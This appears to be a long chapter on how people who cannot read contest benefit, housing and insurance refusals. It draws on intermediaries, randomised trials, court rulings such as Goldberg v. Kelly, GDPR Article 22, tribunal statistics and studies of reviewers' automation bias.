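Few people who cannot read contest a decision entirely on their own. In Brazil, Josélia de Brito's daughter filed her mother's pension claim. In Hyderabad, a charity helped Bismillah Bee trace the owner of the car that had cost her a ration card. An intermediary is a person or organisation that acts in this way between the affected person and the system. Intermediaries can have three roles:

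- An operator uses the device or fills in the form. A voice assistant can take over part of this work.
- An advocate argues the person's case, finds evidence and presses the agency for an answer.
- A gatekeeper controls something the person cannot do without, such as a signature or the grain itself.

A ration dealer can be a helper, an advocate and a gatekeeper at once. In Jharkhand, the dealer operates the fingerprint device. If a customer's fingerprint check fails, he is often the only person present who could vouch for her or call the food department. She also depends on him to hand over her grain. If he keeps part of it, she has to complain about the person who would normally help her do so.

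Kiosk agents, who run small shops where people pay for help with online services, can be in the same position. An agent may file a woman's grant application and deal with the agency's questions about it. If he also works as a banking agent, he pays her the grant money when she scans her fingerprint on his reader.

### Housing applicants near Chennai and Boston

*Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of what advocates do. It draws on interviews with 44 people about applying for land or housing and contesting refusals.

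Twenty-nine of the people interviewed lived or worked in a mostly rural area near Chennai, in southern India. Twenty of them were applicants from the Irula, an Indigenous community. The others were two coordinators and a lawyer from a local charity, and six officials. The applicants wanted a *patta*, a free land deed that they needed before they could build a house. The other 15 interviews took place in two cities near Boston, with six applicants, two case managers, three lawyers and four housing authority staff. These applicants were seeking public housing or rent vouchers, or trying to keep them.

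Karusala and colleagues describe the helpers' work as accompaniment, a concept the physician and anthropologist Paul Farmer developed in community health programmes in Haiti and the United States. A helper who accompanies someone learns from them what they need and stays until that person, not the helper, considers the task finished. A clerk who fills in a customer's form and then calls the next one is an operator but isn't accompanying the customer.

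Near Chennai, the charity's coordinators were Irula themselves. They went door to door to find out which documents each family had. Officials sometimes claimed they had never received an application, and some asked for bribes before they would acknowledge one. The coordinators therefore kept a dated copy and asked the official to sign it at every follow-up meeting. If that failed, they could make a formal request for information or hand the application to the head of the district, who would tell the responsible officer to deal with it. As a last resort, the charity's lawyer could petition the state's high court.

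The obstacles near Boston were deadlines and legal language. People could wait for years and then have about ten days to answer a letter. One woman checked on her application for roughly a decade, until staff told her she was no longer on the list and should reapply. Lawyers knew which facts counted. A tenant facing the loss of a home might apologise and promise that the problem would not happen again. A lawyer would explain that the tenant was in treatment for anxiety and depression and that a doctor would review the medication, which would give the housing authority a reason to change its decision.

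Neither site used algorithms for these decisions, and Karusala and colleagues acknowledge that introducing them could change how people contest a refusal. Some tactics would probably still work. A signed, dated copy is just as useful against an agency that uses software, and a customer who fails a fingerprint check needs one even more. But a coordinator who has spent years getting to know an official can achieve little by persuasion if the official cannot override the database.

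The researchers found most of their applicants through the charity, lawyers and case managers, so people who had nobody to help them are probably underrepresented.

### Winning an appeal without knowing the reason

One of the Boston applicants was a mother from El Salvador who was losing her home after other tenants complained about her young son. The housing authority refused her priority for a new one. Her case manager explained the refusal and guided her through an appeal, which she won. When asked afterwards whether she knew the reason, she answered, "I still don't understand actually why we were denied."

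Her case shows that people can sometimes contest a decision without understanding it themselves. Somebody had to understand the refusal, but it could be the case manager. Much of the research on explanations assumes that the person contesting a decision has to understand it first.

The chain from refusal to correction, with its invented rates, shows how much this could matter. In that example, half of the people who learned of a refusal understood it, and 210 of 10,000 wrongful refusals ended in a correction. Suppose helpers understood the refusal on behalf of half of the others. The rate would rise from 0.5 to 0.75, and there would be 315 corrections. If the helpers also raised the rate of reaching a channel from 0.4 to 0.6 and the rate of filing from 0.5 to 0.75, there would be

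10,000 × 0.7 × 0.75 × 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.3 ≈ 709.

A helper who only explains the letter achieves much less than one who also comes along to the office.

Even people with a helper should understand some of their own case, because often only they know the decisive fact. A case manager can see the deposit of 200 in the file of the woman with the funeral money, but cannot know that it came from her sister. People also need some understanding to notice a bad helper, because an advocate who misread the refusal or never filed the appeal could sound as reassuring as a good one.

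Winning one appeal may not make a person willing to contest the next refusal. The mother from El Salvador had not wanted to appeal, because she was grateful to be in the United States and did not want to cause trouble. After winning, she said she would not appeal again. The Indian borrowers who felt too indebted to loan apps to criticise them had a similar attitude.

An agency could prepare two explanations of a refusal, one for the helper and one for the affected person. The helper needs the rule, the records and the deadline. The affected person needs to know that the agency refused her, that the decision can change, what the helper will say on her behalf and what she could lose. She also needs the facts that counted against her put to her as questions she can answer, such as "Who sent you 200 on the twelfth of March?"

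### An interface for social counsellors

In *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) designed an explanation interface to help social counsellors understand and contest the results of a system that uses a model to detect welfare fraud.

The researchers developed the interface with counsellors. They used the information counsellors need to set requirements for what the interface should do and how easy it should be to use. They then built and evaluated simple drafts, followed by more finished versions.

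The counsellors prioritised information about the procedure and tools for exploring the model's predictions interactively. They wanted explanations to be concise and easy to understand. They also wanted them to take account of how the information might affect clients emotionally, because a client may be learning for the first time that an agency suspects her of fraud. The explanations helped counsellors find grounds for a challenge and discuss them with clients, and a conversational format let counsellors ask whatever they needed to know. Schmude and colleagues conclude that human intervention remains crucial.

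The interest in exploring predictions contrasts with interviews about Amsterdam's holiday rental system, in which participants who knew little about AI mostly saw no use in learning how the model worked. A counsellor has more reason to learn this, because it will help with later clients too. For example, a counsellor might change one entry at a time and find that the suspicion depends on a record of a second adult in the household. She could then ask the client whether anyone else lives there.

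For this to work, an agency would have to let outsiders query its fraud model, and it may fear that counsellors will teach people how to avoid detection. It could limit the tool to the client's own case and log the queries. Finding out whether the tool helps clients win more often would require comparing real appeals with and without it.

### Trials of help with applications

Interviews can show how helpers work, but not how many people would have failed without them. Randomised trials can measure this because chance decides who gets help. Several trials have tested help with first applications, which involve much the same forms, documents and journeys as an appeal, although the applicant is not yet disputing anything.

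Gupta (2017), in *Perils of the Paperwork*, studied a pension for poor widows and divorced or abandoned women in Delhi. It paid 1,500 rupees a month, about 70 per cent of what a typical person in the city consumed, yet two-thirds of eligible women did not receive it. An applicant had to fill in a three-page form, attach several documents, get her state legislator's signature and hand everything in at a district office. J-PAL, the research network that supported the trial, reports in its summary, *Providing Information and Application Assistance to Improve Social Pension Enrollment in India*, that less than 1 per cent of the women surveyed could complete the application by themselves.

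The trial assigned 1,257 women in 75 slums to four groups. The first group received no help, and the second received information about the pension. In the third group, field workers also helped the women fill in the form. In the fourth, they also offered to go with the women to the legislator's office. The table shows the results a few months later, from Gupta's *Online Appendix For "Perils of the Paperwork"* (2025).

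| Step completed | No help | Added by information | Added by help with the form | Added by help with the form and the visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obtained a form | 23% | 12 points | 26 points | 33 points |
| Had it filled in | 22% | 11 points | 26 points | 31 points |
| Got the legislator's signature | 19% | 6 points | 10 points | 17 points |
| Had it accepted at the district office | 15% | 4 points | 6 points | 11 points |

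The 4-point gain from information alone could be due to chance. Help with the form produced a large gain at first, but about three-quarters of it had disappeared by the final step. Judging the programme by the number of completed forms would greatly overestimate its effect.

About 70 per cent of the women were illiterate. Information alone increased completed applications only among women who could read. With help, illiterate women got further, but at the district office stage the effect of help on them could not be distinguished from the negligible effect of information alone. Nobody went with them to that office, an average round trip of nearly three hours. One woman said that people who cannot read have to keep asking for directions. The obvious remedy is to accompany them on this last journey too, though the trial did not test it.

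Many women could not have benefited from this help. Before the trial began, Gupta excluded 1,013 of the 2,538 women surveyed because they lacked a required document and in most cases had not applied for it. Among the participants, document problems also accounted for 33 of the 48 refused signatures. A field worker can fill in a form in half an hour, but replacing a missing death certificate or divorce paper may take months.

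The trial also shows that those who help with applications can be gatekeepers too. In the group without help from field workers, 60 per cent of the women who obtained a form got it from the legislator's office, where staff also helped to fill it in and which then had to sign it. Among women who did not usually turn to their legislator, the field workers' help raised the share who completed an application by 15 percentage points. It made no difference to those who did. Gupta found no sign that legislators sold signatures or reserved them for supporters. The advantage of knowing the legislator seems to have come from getting the form filled in the way the office wanted. Even so, politicians benefit when voters depend on their office for a pension.

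### Who accepts help

The Delhi field workers went to the women. Programmes that wait for people to respond reach a different group.

*Take-Up and Targeting* (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2019) reports a trial with about 30,000 people aged 60 and over in Pennsylvania who probably qualified for food benefits but did not receive them. A third got no letter, a third got a letter with the state's phone number, and a third got a similar letter with the number of a charity whose staff would fill in and submit the application. After nine months, 6 per cent of those sent no letter were receiving the benefit, compared with 11 per cent of those given the state's number and 18 per cent of those given the charity's.

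Information alone cost about 20 dollars for each additional recipient, and information with assistance cost about 60. For every 100 people contacted, information alone added 5 recipients for 100 dollars, and information with assistance added 12 for 720. The 7 extra recipients cost roughly 89 dollars each, which is little compared with an average benefit of 1,500 dollars a year.

But about 70 per cent of the people who got a letter never called, and they appeared needier than those who did. People who enrolled because of either letter were healthier, had higher incomes and were more likely to speak English as their main language than those who enrolled without one. Offering help by letter also works poorly for people who cannot read.

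*Take-up of Social Benefits* (Castell, Gurgand and colleagues, 2025) found that meetings with social services in France increased job seekers' take-up of new benefits by 29 per cent, while an online tool that calculated their entitlements had no effect. But the people who would have gained most from a meeting were the least likely to attend.

Near Boston, refusal letters gave contact details for legal services, but this did not ensure that people used the services. Harvard CRCS suggests that the system should ask applicants whether they want somebody to contact them. An agency could ask everyone it refuses, by phone or at the counter, and give an advocate the names of those who say yes, so that the advocate makes the next call.

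### Offers of a lawyer in unemployment appeals

*Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (Greiner and Pattanayak, 2012) reports a surprising result from one of the few randomised trials of help with actual appeals. The trial took place at a respected Harvard clinic where law students represent people in disputes over unemployment benefits. In these appeals, a judge reviewed the case afresh. The clinic had more requests than it could accept, so the researchers drew lots to decide which claimants would be offered representation. Of 207 claimants, 78 received an offer.

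The claimants with an offer won 76 per cent of their cases, and the others won 72 per cent. The difference could easily be due to chance. The offers delayed decisions, which took 53 days on average instead of 37. The typical delay was about ten days for claimants whose first application had been refused. About a third of the clinic's usual clients had been wrongly refused, so for many of them an offer probably meant a longer wait without income, although they would later receive the arrears.

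Dozens of earlier studies compared people with and without a representative, and many found a large advantage for those who had one. Greiner and Pattanayak reject nearly all of this evidence, mainly because the two groups differ in other ways. Lawyers choose their clients, and people who look for a lawyer may be more determined or have better documents.

This can mislead. Suppose that, with or without a lawyer, 500 claimants with strong cases win 80 per cent of the time and 500 with weak cases win 40 per cent. Lawyers accept 300 of the strong cases and 100 of the weak ones.

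| | Strong cases | Weak cases | Wins | Share won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a lawyer | 300 | 100 | 280 | 70% |
| Without a lawyer | 200 | 400 | 320 | 53% |

The lawyers seem to add 17 percentage points, although they didn't change any results. If people looked for a lawyer mainly when their case was difficult, the bias would go the other way, and a simple comparison would hide a real benefit.

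The trial avoids this problem, but it measured the effect of an offer, which is smaller than the effect of a lawyer. Probably around 39 per cent of the claimants without an offer found help elsewhere. Suppose that 95 per cent of those with an offer used a representative, and that having one raised anybody's chance of winning by 10 percentage points. The offers would then have raised the share of wins by only

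(0.95 − 0.39) × 10 = 5.6 points,

which is close to the observed difference and too small to detect with 207 cases. The result is therefore compatible with lawyers who help quite a lot and with lawyers who do not help at all. Greiner and Pattanayak themselves reached no firm conclusion about the effect of actually having a representative.

The appeals system may also have left lawyers less to do. An official had already gathered the documents, and the judge asked the first questions and let people tell their story. An advocate could make more difference in a court that expects people to present their own evidence. Results from eviction cases are mixed. In one Massachusetts district court, tenants offered full representation did better than those given limited help. *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012) made a similar comparison in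 a housing court and found no statistically significant difference.

None of this shows that people who cannot read would do as well alone. The unemployment claimants had called the clinic after receiving a form listing organisations that could help them, so people who could not read that list would rarely have entered the trial. Almost nine in ten of the claimants spoke English at home, and 44 per cent had studied beyond high school.

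### Fees, passwords and dependence

Helpers can also harm the people who need them, most visibly through fees. Some villagers in Jharkhand reported paying 1,600 rupees for services such as linking a phone number, which is more than the monthly widow's pension in Delhi at the time of Gupta's trial. An agent who spends an hour on a form deserves some payment, but a customer who cannot read a price list has no way to tell a fair charge from an invented one.

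Sharing passwords and fingerprints exposes people to much larger losses. In 2020 the *Indian Express* newspaper reported that middlemen in Jharkhand had diverted scholarships meant for poor students from religious minorities. The middlemen worked with banking agents and school staff, used schools' logins to a government website, and collected identity numbers and fingerprints from families. Families seeking a scholarship have to give an honest helper the same details too.

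Someone who gives a helper her password lets him do anything she could do with her account. He can file her appeal, but he can also replace her bank account number with his own. If the agency sends its messages to his phone, she may never learn that it made a payment. Unlike a fingerprint, a password can be changed later if someone shows her how.

Depending on a gatekeeper can harm people even when the gatekeeper steals nothing. Residents of one village near Chennai told Karusala and colleagues that an elected village leader had put them further down the list for government housing because they had not supported him. The charity's lawyer said that some leaders from dominant castes did not want Irula families to have permanent homes, because the leaders relied on the families' labour. A family that needs such a leader's signature takes a risk when it complains about him.

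*Personalized Information Provision and the Take-Up of Government Benefits* (Amirapu, Clots-Figueras and colleagues, 2024) models the relationship between a person entitled to a benefit and the intermediary who hands it out as a bargain. In its model, people can receive more if they know their entitlements and how to complain, but under some conditions this information also changes the intermediary's strategy.

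A simpler calculation shows why the cost of complaining matters so much. Suppose a woman is entitled to 25 kilograms of grain and knows it. A complaint costs her fares and wages worth 6 kilograms and has a 60 per cent chance of recovering whatever is missing. If *m* kilograms are missing, complaining is worthwhile only if

0.6 × *m* > 6,

or *m* > 10. The dealer can therefore keep up to 10 kilograms without giving her a reason to complain. If a free phone line cuts her cost to 1.5 kilograms, he can keep only 2.5.

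If she also sees a 20 per cent chance that the dealer will take revenge by refusing her next month's grain, complaining carries an additional expected loss of 5 kilograms. The amount he can safely keep then rises to about 11 kilograms, more than before the phone line existed. So a complaints line will achieve little if the dealer can find out who called.

### What a sound arrangement needs

The agency should record who may act for an applicant, in which case and until when. The applicant could give this authority in a recorded call or with an inked thumbprint. The helper would have his own login, so the system records his actions under his name and she never has to share her password. This login would let him read her file and lodge an appeal but not change her bank account details. Karusala and colleagues suggest letting applicants name an intermediary, such as a case manager, to whom the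 agency can send messages. The applicant should get these messages too, or a dishonest helper could hide a refusal or a payment. She should also be able to cancel the authority with one phone call.

**Access to the case file.** The Harvard students usually began by copying the agency's file, which often contained the employer's version of events. An advocate for the woman with the funeral money needs the list of deposits, because otherwise he can only insist that her income is low. If people have ten days to answer and the agency takes two weeks to send the file, the ten days should start when the advocate receives it. He needs only the records that the agency used for the decision.

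Charging applicants for help excludes the poorest people. If the agency that made the decision pays the helpers, they have a reason not to annoy it. Paying helpers per form rewards speed, and paying them per successful appeal encourages them to choose easy cases, as the lawyers did in the invented example. A separate legal aid fund that pays for helpers' time, including home visits, avoids most of these problems, although its funders can still cut the money.

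Agency staff can help too, but people should not have to rely on them alone. One housing authority worker near Boston waited a few extra days before sending refusals to people in homeless shelters, who did not check their post regularly. She also sent translated letters to applicants she knew did not speak English, but applicants she had never met could not count on the same help.

A person must be able to complain about a helper without using the helper's device, and the complaint has to go to an office that the helper does not control. Each receipt should show the helper's number.

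Many people will still be afraid to complain, so the agency should also call some customers at random and ask what they paid and whether the money or grain arrived. If an agent cheats one customer in ten, calling 20 of the agent's customers gives about an 88 per cent chance of reaching at least one who was cheated. The agent cannot tell whether an investigation began with a complaint or a random call, which makes it harder to retaliate against whoever complained.

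Having another dealer or agent to go to also helps, because a threat to turn people away then matters less. Where a village has only one ration shop, the food department would have to deliver the grain some other way while it investigates the dealer.

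## Review by a human being

A phone line or a helper can get an objection to the agency, but somebody there has to be able to act on it. Human review means that a person who can change the result examines a refusal after the software has issued it. Several similar procedures correct far fewer errors. The table applies each to the woman with the funeral money, whose deposits totaled 650, over the limit of 600.

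| Procedure | What happens | Likely result in her case |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the first decision | An official confirms the software's result before it takes effect | The official sees 650 and a limit of 600, and confirms the refusal |
| Rerun | Software or an official repeats the same check on the same records | 650 again |
| Human review of the file | Someone who did not make the decision reads the existing records | The reviewer may wonder about the 200 but cannot tell that it was a gift |
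| Fresh review | The reviewer considers new evidence and decides the case again from the start | She explains the gift, her sister confirms it, and the reviewer can decide whether it counts as income |

People appealing grant decisions in South Africa may not add evidence, so the appeal effectively repeats the original assessment. Even where a law requires a human reviewer, it may limit that person to the existing file, so the applicant does not necessarily get a fresh review.

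Having a person approve automated decisions may add little protection. From 2013, Michigan used MiDAS, a system that applied fixed rules to detect unemployment fraud. Robert Charette reported in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018 that the state later re-examined the fraud findings. It found that 85 per cent of the 40,195 made by the software alone were wrong, as were 44 per cent of the 22,589 in which staff had some part. Staff therefore let through thousands of false accusations. They may have handled different kinds of cases, so they may not deserve credit for the whole difference in error rates.

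To correct an error, a reviewer generally needs:

- **New evidence.** The affected person must be able to add facts, including by speaking.
- **Authority to overrule.** A ration dealer may recognise the bricklayer whose fingerprint fails, but cannot help him if the device has no manual override.
- **Time.** An official who has to clear 250 cases in a seven-hour day has less than two minutes for each.
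- **Another source.** If a tax database still lists a job that ended, the reviewer has to ask the employer or the applicant, because the database will only repeat the mistake.

### Why the Supreme Court required a hearing in person

The best-known legal argument for hearing welfare recipients in person predates automated decisions. In the US Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York residents challenged the way officials ended their welfare payments. The city's procedure had four steps:

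1. A caseworker who doubted that someone still qualified discussed it with them, and could then recommend ending the payments.
2. If a supervisor agreed, the recipient got a letter with the reasons and had seven days to ask for a review.
3. A higher official read the file and any written statement from the recipient, who could not appear in person.
4. If this official agreed too, the payments stopped at once. Only then could the recipient have a full hearing before an independent officer, and receive the arrears if they won.

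State rules required that hearing within 10 working days of the request and a decision within another 12. The officials conceded in court that they did not meet these deadlines.

By five votes to three, the justices ruled that the recipient must have a hearing before the payments stop. They weighed the recipient's loss against the government's interest in acting quickly and cheaply. A dismissed official or a blacklisted contractor can usually survive until a later hearing, but a welfare recipient who qualifies may lose "the very means by which to live while he waits". Having to look for food and rent money also leaves the person less able to fight the decision, so a late hearing is both more harmful and more likely to reach the wrong result. The majority accepted that hearings cost money and that the state would rarely recover payments made to ineligible people in the meantime, but thought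 prompt hearings could limit the expense.

The majority also said that a hearing must suit "the capacities and circumstances of those who are to be heard", and explained why a written statement was not enough. Most recipients "lack the educational attainment necessary to write effectively" and cannot get professional help. In writing, they must guess which point will matter, because they cannot respond to what the official seems to doubt. A written statement is also a poor basis for judging whether a person is telling the truth. The caseworker could not speak for the recipient either, because the caseworker had usually gathered the evidence against them.

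The hearing could be informal. The recipient had to be able to speak, present evidence, question hostile witnesses and bring a lawyer, though the state did not have to provide one. The official in charge had to give reasons and rely only on the rules and the evidence at the hearing, and could not have taken part in the original decision. The justices found no fault with the city's notice, and thought a letter and a conversation together were probably the best way to inform recipients.

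Justice Hugo Black objected in his dissent that the government would have to keep paying people it knew were ineligible, including some who had committed fraud. He also predicted that agencies would respond by investigating applicants for much longer before paying them anything. This concern is serious because the ruling protects people who already receive a benefit but gives no similar protection to first-time applicants while they wait.

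### How later cases narrowed the ruling

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before an oral hearing. It set out a test with three factors: the person's interest, the risk of a wrong decision and how far an extra safeguard would reduce it, and the cost to the government. In simplified form, the test requires the safeguard if

*r* × *L* > *C*,

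where *r* is the reduction in the probability of a wrongful termination, *L* is the harm that one would cause, and *C* is the cost of the safeguard. Suppose that a hearing reduces the probability of error from 20 to 10 per cent and costs 80. If a wrongful termination causes harm worth 1,000, the hearing saves 100 on average and is worth holding. If the harm is only 500, it saves 50 and is not.

The justices thought both *L* and *r* were lower than in *Goldberg*. People did not have to be poor to get disability benefits, so someone who lost them might have other income or could apply for welfare. The decisions also rested largely on doctors' reports, which the justices considered better suited to written review than disputes about someone's truthfulness.

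This test can fail people who cannot write, because *r* varies between individuals. A hearing adds a great deal for a claimant who could not send a letter, but little for one who has already sent a clear one. The Court, however, judges procedures by "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". If most recipients of a benefit write adequately, the minority who do not may get a procedure that suits the majority.

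The Court narrowed the protection again in *Atkins v. Parker* (1985). After Congress changed the food stamp rules, Massachusetts sent households a general notice that didn't state each household's new benefit amount, and the justices considered this sufficient. An agency whose software applies a new rule to everyone at once can cite that case, although a household still needs its own figures to notice a miscalculation.

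### The European right to human intervention

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right to demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the result when software alone makes a decision based on a contract or consent, as with most loans. If a law authorises the automated decision, as is common in welfare, that law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not list them. A refused borrower may therefore have a clearer right to a human reviewer than a refused benefit claimant.

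Under guidelines from the European data protection authorities, an employee who merely passes on the software's result does not count as human involvement. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the result. But the reviewer can work for the company that refused the loan, and the article does not require a meeting or a call.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus. This package is separate from the regulation that postponed parts of the AI Act. The existing article gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The proposal instead stated when organisations may make them. It would also have let a company call an automated decision "necessary" for a contract even if an employee could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, criticised the move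 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, the national governments' first compromise draft dropped the amendment. In May, a draft from the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the governments, reinstated the amendment but restored the wording about a person's right and kept human intervention. Its preamble adds that a company may use software alone even if a human could have decided. The governments settled their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks on a final text can begin once the European Parliament has its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The existing Article 22 therefore still applies.

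Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally permits decisions by software alone as long as people can obtain human intervention and contest the result, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. This makes the quality of the review more important, because more decisions may reach people before any human has looked at them.

### Hearings in British benefit tribunals

Britain's social security tribunals publish some of the best data on what fresh review achieves. Most of the appeals concern Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a disability benefit that officials award after a health assessment, so the original decisions are mainly human judgements. A claimant must ask the department to reconsider before appealing to an independent tribunal.

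Claimants who get a hearing often win. *Tribunal statistics quarterly* (2026) reports that the tribunals closed 31,000 cases from April to June 2026, 65 per cent of them at a hearing, and changed the decision in the claimant's favour in 60 per cent of those hearings. Yet tribunals overturn only 3 per cent of all initial PIP decisions, according to *Personal Independence Payment official statistics to April 2026* (2026). The figures differ mainly because few decisions reach a hearing. The two sides in *Mathews* argued over the same kind of gap, with reversal rates from 3.3 to 58.6 per cent depending on which decisions they counted. Neither kind of rate shows how many decisions were wrong, because the lower one includes unchallenged decisions as if they were all correct and the higher one leaves them out.

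Many decisions change before a hearing. *The cost of not getting Personal Independence Payment decisions right the first time* (2024) counts 780,000 claims in 2019/20, of which 92,200 had their award changed at reconsideration and 59,400 at appeal. More recently, the department changed its decision before the hearing in 19 per cent of appeals against initial decisions, and in 45 per cent of appeals against reviews of existing awards. An early change spares claimants a long wait, but it can come as an offer that they are poorly placed to judge. After one disabled claimant went to court, the department agreed in 2021 to change its practice of phoning disabled claimants with such offers.

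A government table, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment*, gives the main reason that tribunals recorded when they overturned a PIP decision.

| Main reason | 2014 | 2019 | 2023, to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing oral evidence | 75% | 43% | 37% |
| A different conclusion on substantially the same facts | 14% | 41% | 56% |
| Convincing new documents | 6% | 4% | 1% |
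| Other | 4% | 12% | 6% |

Spoken evidence changed decisions far more often than new documents, which hardly ever did. This supports the argument in *Goldberg* and is encouraging for people who have no papers to send. The growth of the second category shows that an independent reviewer can also correct a decision without any new evidence, at least when the decision was a judgement about how far someone can walk or whether they can cook. Review without new evidence would help much less with a faulty record, or with the funeral gift, which a judge could not recognise unless somebody explained it.

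In older British figures, claimants won about 48 per cent of social security appeals with an oral hearing and 15 per cent of those decided on paper. Some of this gap comes from differences between the claimants who choose each route. Those who choose a hearing may have an adviser or a stronger case, while those who choose a decision on paper may have little hope of winning or be afraid to appear before a judge.

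The table allows a rough estimate of how much speaking matters. If tribunals had upheld every decision that they overturned mainly because of oral evidence, a success rate of 60 per cent would fall to

60 × (1 − 0.37) ≈ 38 per cent.

That is still far above 15 per cent, so selection probably explains a good part of the gap. But the figures come from different years and cover different benefits, and a judge who has met the claimant may also read the same facts more sympathetically.

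Hearings by phone can work too. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, a report by the British law reform charity JUSTICE, says that tribunal judges and medical members found the telephone hearings held during the pandemic generally successful. They ran those hearings, and claimants may have found them harder. For someone who cannot read or travel, a phone hearing is at least closer than a written form to what *Goldberg* required.

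### Refusals by American health insurers

In the United States, many patients need their insurer's permission before an expensive treatment. Staff review these requests with software, which increasingly includes AI. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, covers private plans within Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. The insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of these refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of the refusals that were appealed. The published figures do not separate automated refusals from others.

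It is tempting to conclude that four out of five refusals were wrong. The figures establish only that insurers reversed

0.115 × 0.807 ≈ 9.3 per cent

of all refusals, or about 380,000. The other 88.5 per cent were never appealed, and their error rate could be anything. Doctors know which refusals are worth disputing, so appealed cases are probably stronger than the rest. Some refusals were also reasonable at the time because the doctor had left out a document. On the other hand, patients with good cases may have given up, especially if nobody in the clinic had time to help.

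The reversal rate depends as much on the reviewer as on the refusals. It ranged from 51 per cent at Kaiser to 95.5 per cent at Centene. A later analysis, KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), compares three markets in 2025. It covers only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests, so its lower rate for Medicare plans does not show a decline since 2024.

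| Market | Refusals reversed on appeal, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Private Medicare plans | 67% |
| Private Medicaid plans | 47% |
| Plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace | 43% |

One possible reason for the difference is that a Medicare case goes automatically to an independent reviewer when the insurer upholds its refusal, while cases in the other two markets do not. The health department's inspector general has suggested that insurers may check their own work more carefully if they expect an outsider to review it. Automatic referral would also suit people with low literacy, since they would not have to understand a second letter or file a second appeal, but it does not help those who never file a first one.

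### Bihar's grievance hearings

The Indian state of Bihar gives people a hearing over a much wider range of complaints. Under a 2015 law, a resident can complain about a public service or scheme to a special officer, who calls the complainant and the responsible official to a hearing and must settle the matter within 60 working days. An official who claims an application never arrived has to say so in front of the person who handed it in.

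The most rigorous evidence concerns local politics rather than individual refusals. In a randomised trial, the economists Chinmaya Kumar and M. R. Sharan offered elected ward representatives help with filing complaints about public works that had stalled because higher officials withheld the money. The help improved the delivery of these works, which suggests that the hearings can get officials to act on requests they would otherwise ignore. However, the trial does not show what happens to people who face the procedure alone, because the representatives were offered help with filing. They also have more standing than a widow whose ration card has disappeared. Counts of settled complaints do not show how such people fare either, because an officer can close a case without the complainant getting anything.

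### Whether reviewers defer to the software

A reviewer who sees the software's answer may simply agree with it, a tendency known as automation bias. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured it in a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists classified breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were correct about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct in 20 per cent of cases and the most experienced in 46 per cent, so even the most experienced were not a reliable check on the system.

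Public officials do not always defer in this way. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment on the general public, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person concerned. The civil servants did not do this, perhaps because a scandal over childcare benefits had recently made discrimination by algorithms a national issue.

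Evidence from a real office is more encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff use a risk score from a machine-learning model to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. A technical fault caused the system to display some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the score in those cases, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Unlike the radiologists, who had only the scan, the staff had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could notice when the score did not fit.

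Changing the order in which reviewers see information may also help. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, people relied less on wrong AI advice under some designs, such as one that made them decide for themselves before seeing it. They also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced their reliance most. An agency that asked its reviewers which design they preferred might therefore choose one that made them less careful. It would be safer for the reviewer to talk to the applicant and note a provisional view before opening the software's result.

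### Feeling fairly treated and getting a correction

Other experiments measure how people judge review procedures, not whether the procedures find errors. In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Henrietta Lyons and colleagues asked participants to choose between hypothetical reviews of an algorithmic decision. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. They rated a human review in which they could take part as the fairest, partly because it seemed most likely to take account of their situation and end in their favour.

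In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) tested the effects of human oversight and the right to contest a decision separately. Their 267 participants read about a fictional procedure for granting a loan for either a holiday or a home. The descriptions varied in whether they included explanations, a human who looked for mistakes in the algorithm's decisions, and a right to contest the result. The right to contest made the procedure seem fairer, and explanations made people feel better informed. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight did either, and it may have made the procedure seem less consistent and more biased.

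The two results are compatible because the human in the loan experiment took part in the original decision, much like an approver, while Lyons and colleagues asked about a reviewer who would reconsider it. People seem to value someone who will listen to them more than someone who checks the software's work in the background. Even with a right to appeal, though, participants in the loan experiment tended to doubt that they would have a voice or any influence on the outcome.

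None of these participants had lost money, and a study of opinions cannot show whether a reviewer catches mistakes. Suppose one office listens patiently to 100 wrongly refused people and corrects 10 of the refusals, while another asks the same number of people three brisk questions each and corrects 70. The first office might well get better ratings. Respect matters in itself, and people who feel humiliated may never appeal again, but an agency that reports only satisfaction could be leaving most wrong refusals uncorrected.

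An agency can directly measure how often its reviewers catch mistakes by mixing refusals it knows to be wrong into their ordinary work. If they catch 70 out of 100, the true rate is probably between about 60 and 80 per cent. The test cases should include mistakes that only a conversation would reveal, such as the funeral gift. Otherwise, reviewers who never call anyone will look better than they are.

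### The objection that review cannot scale

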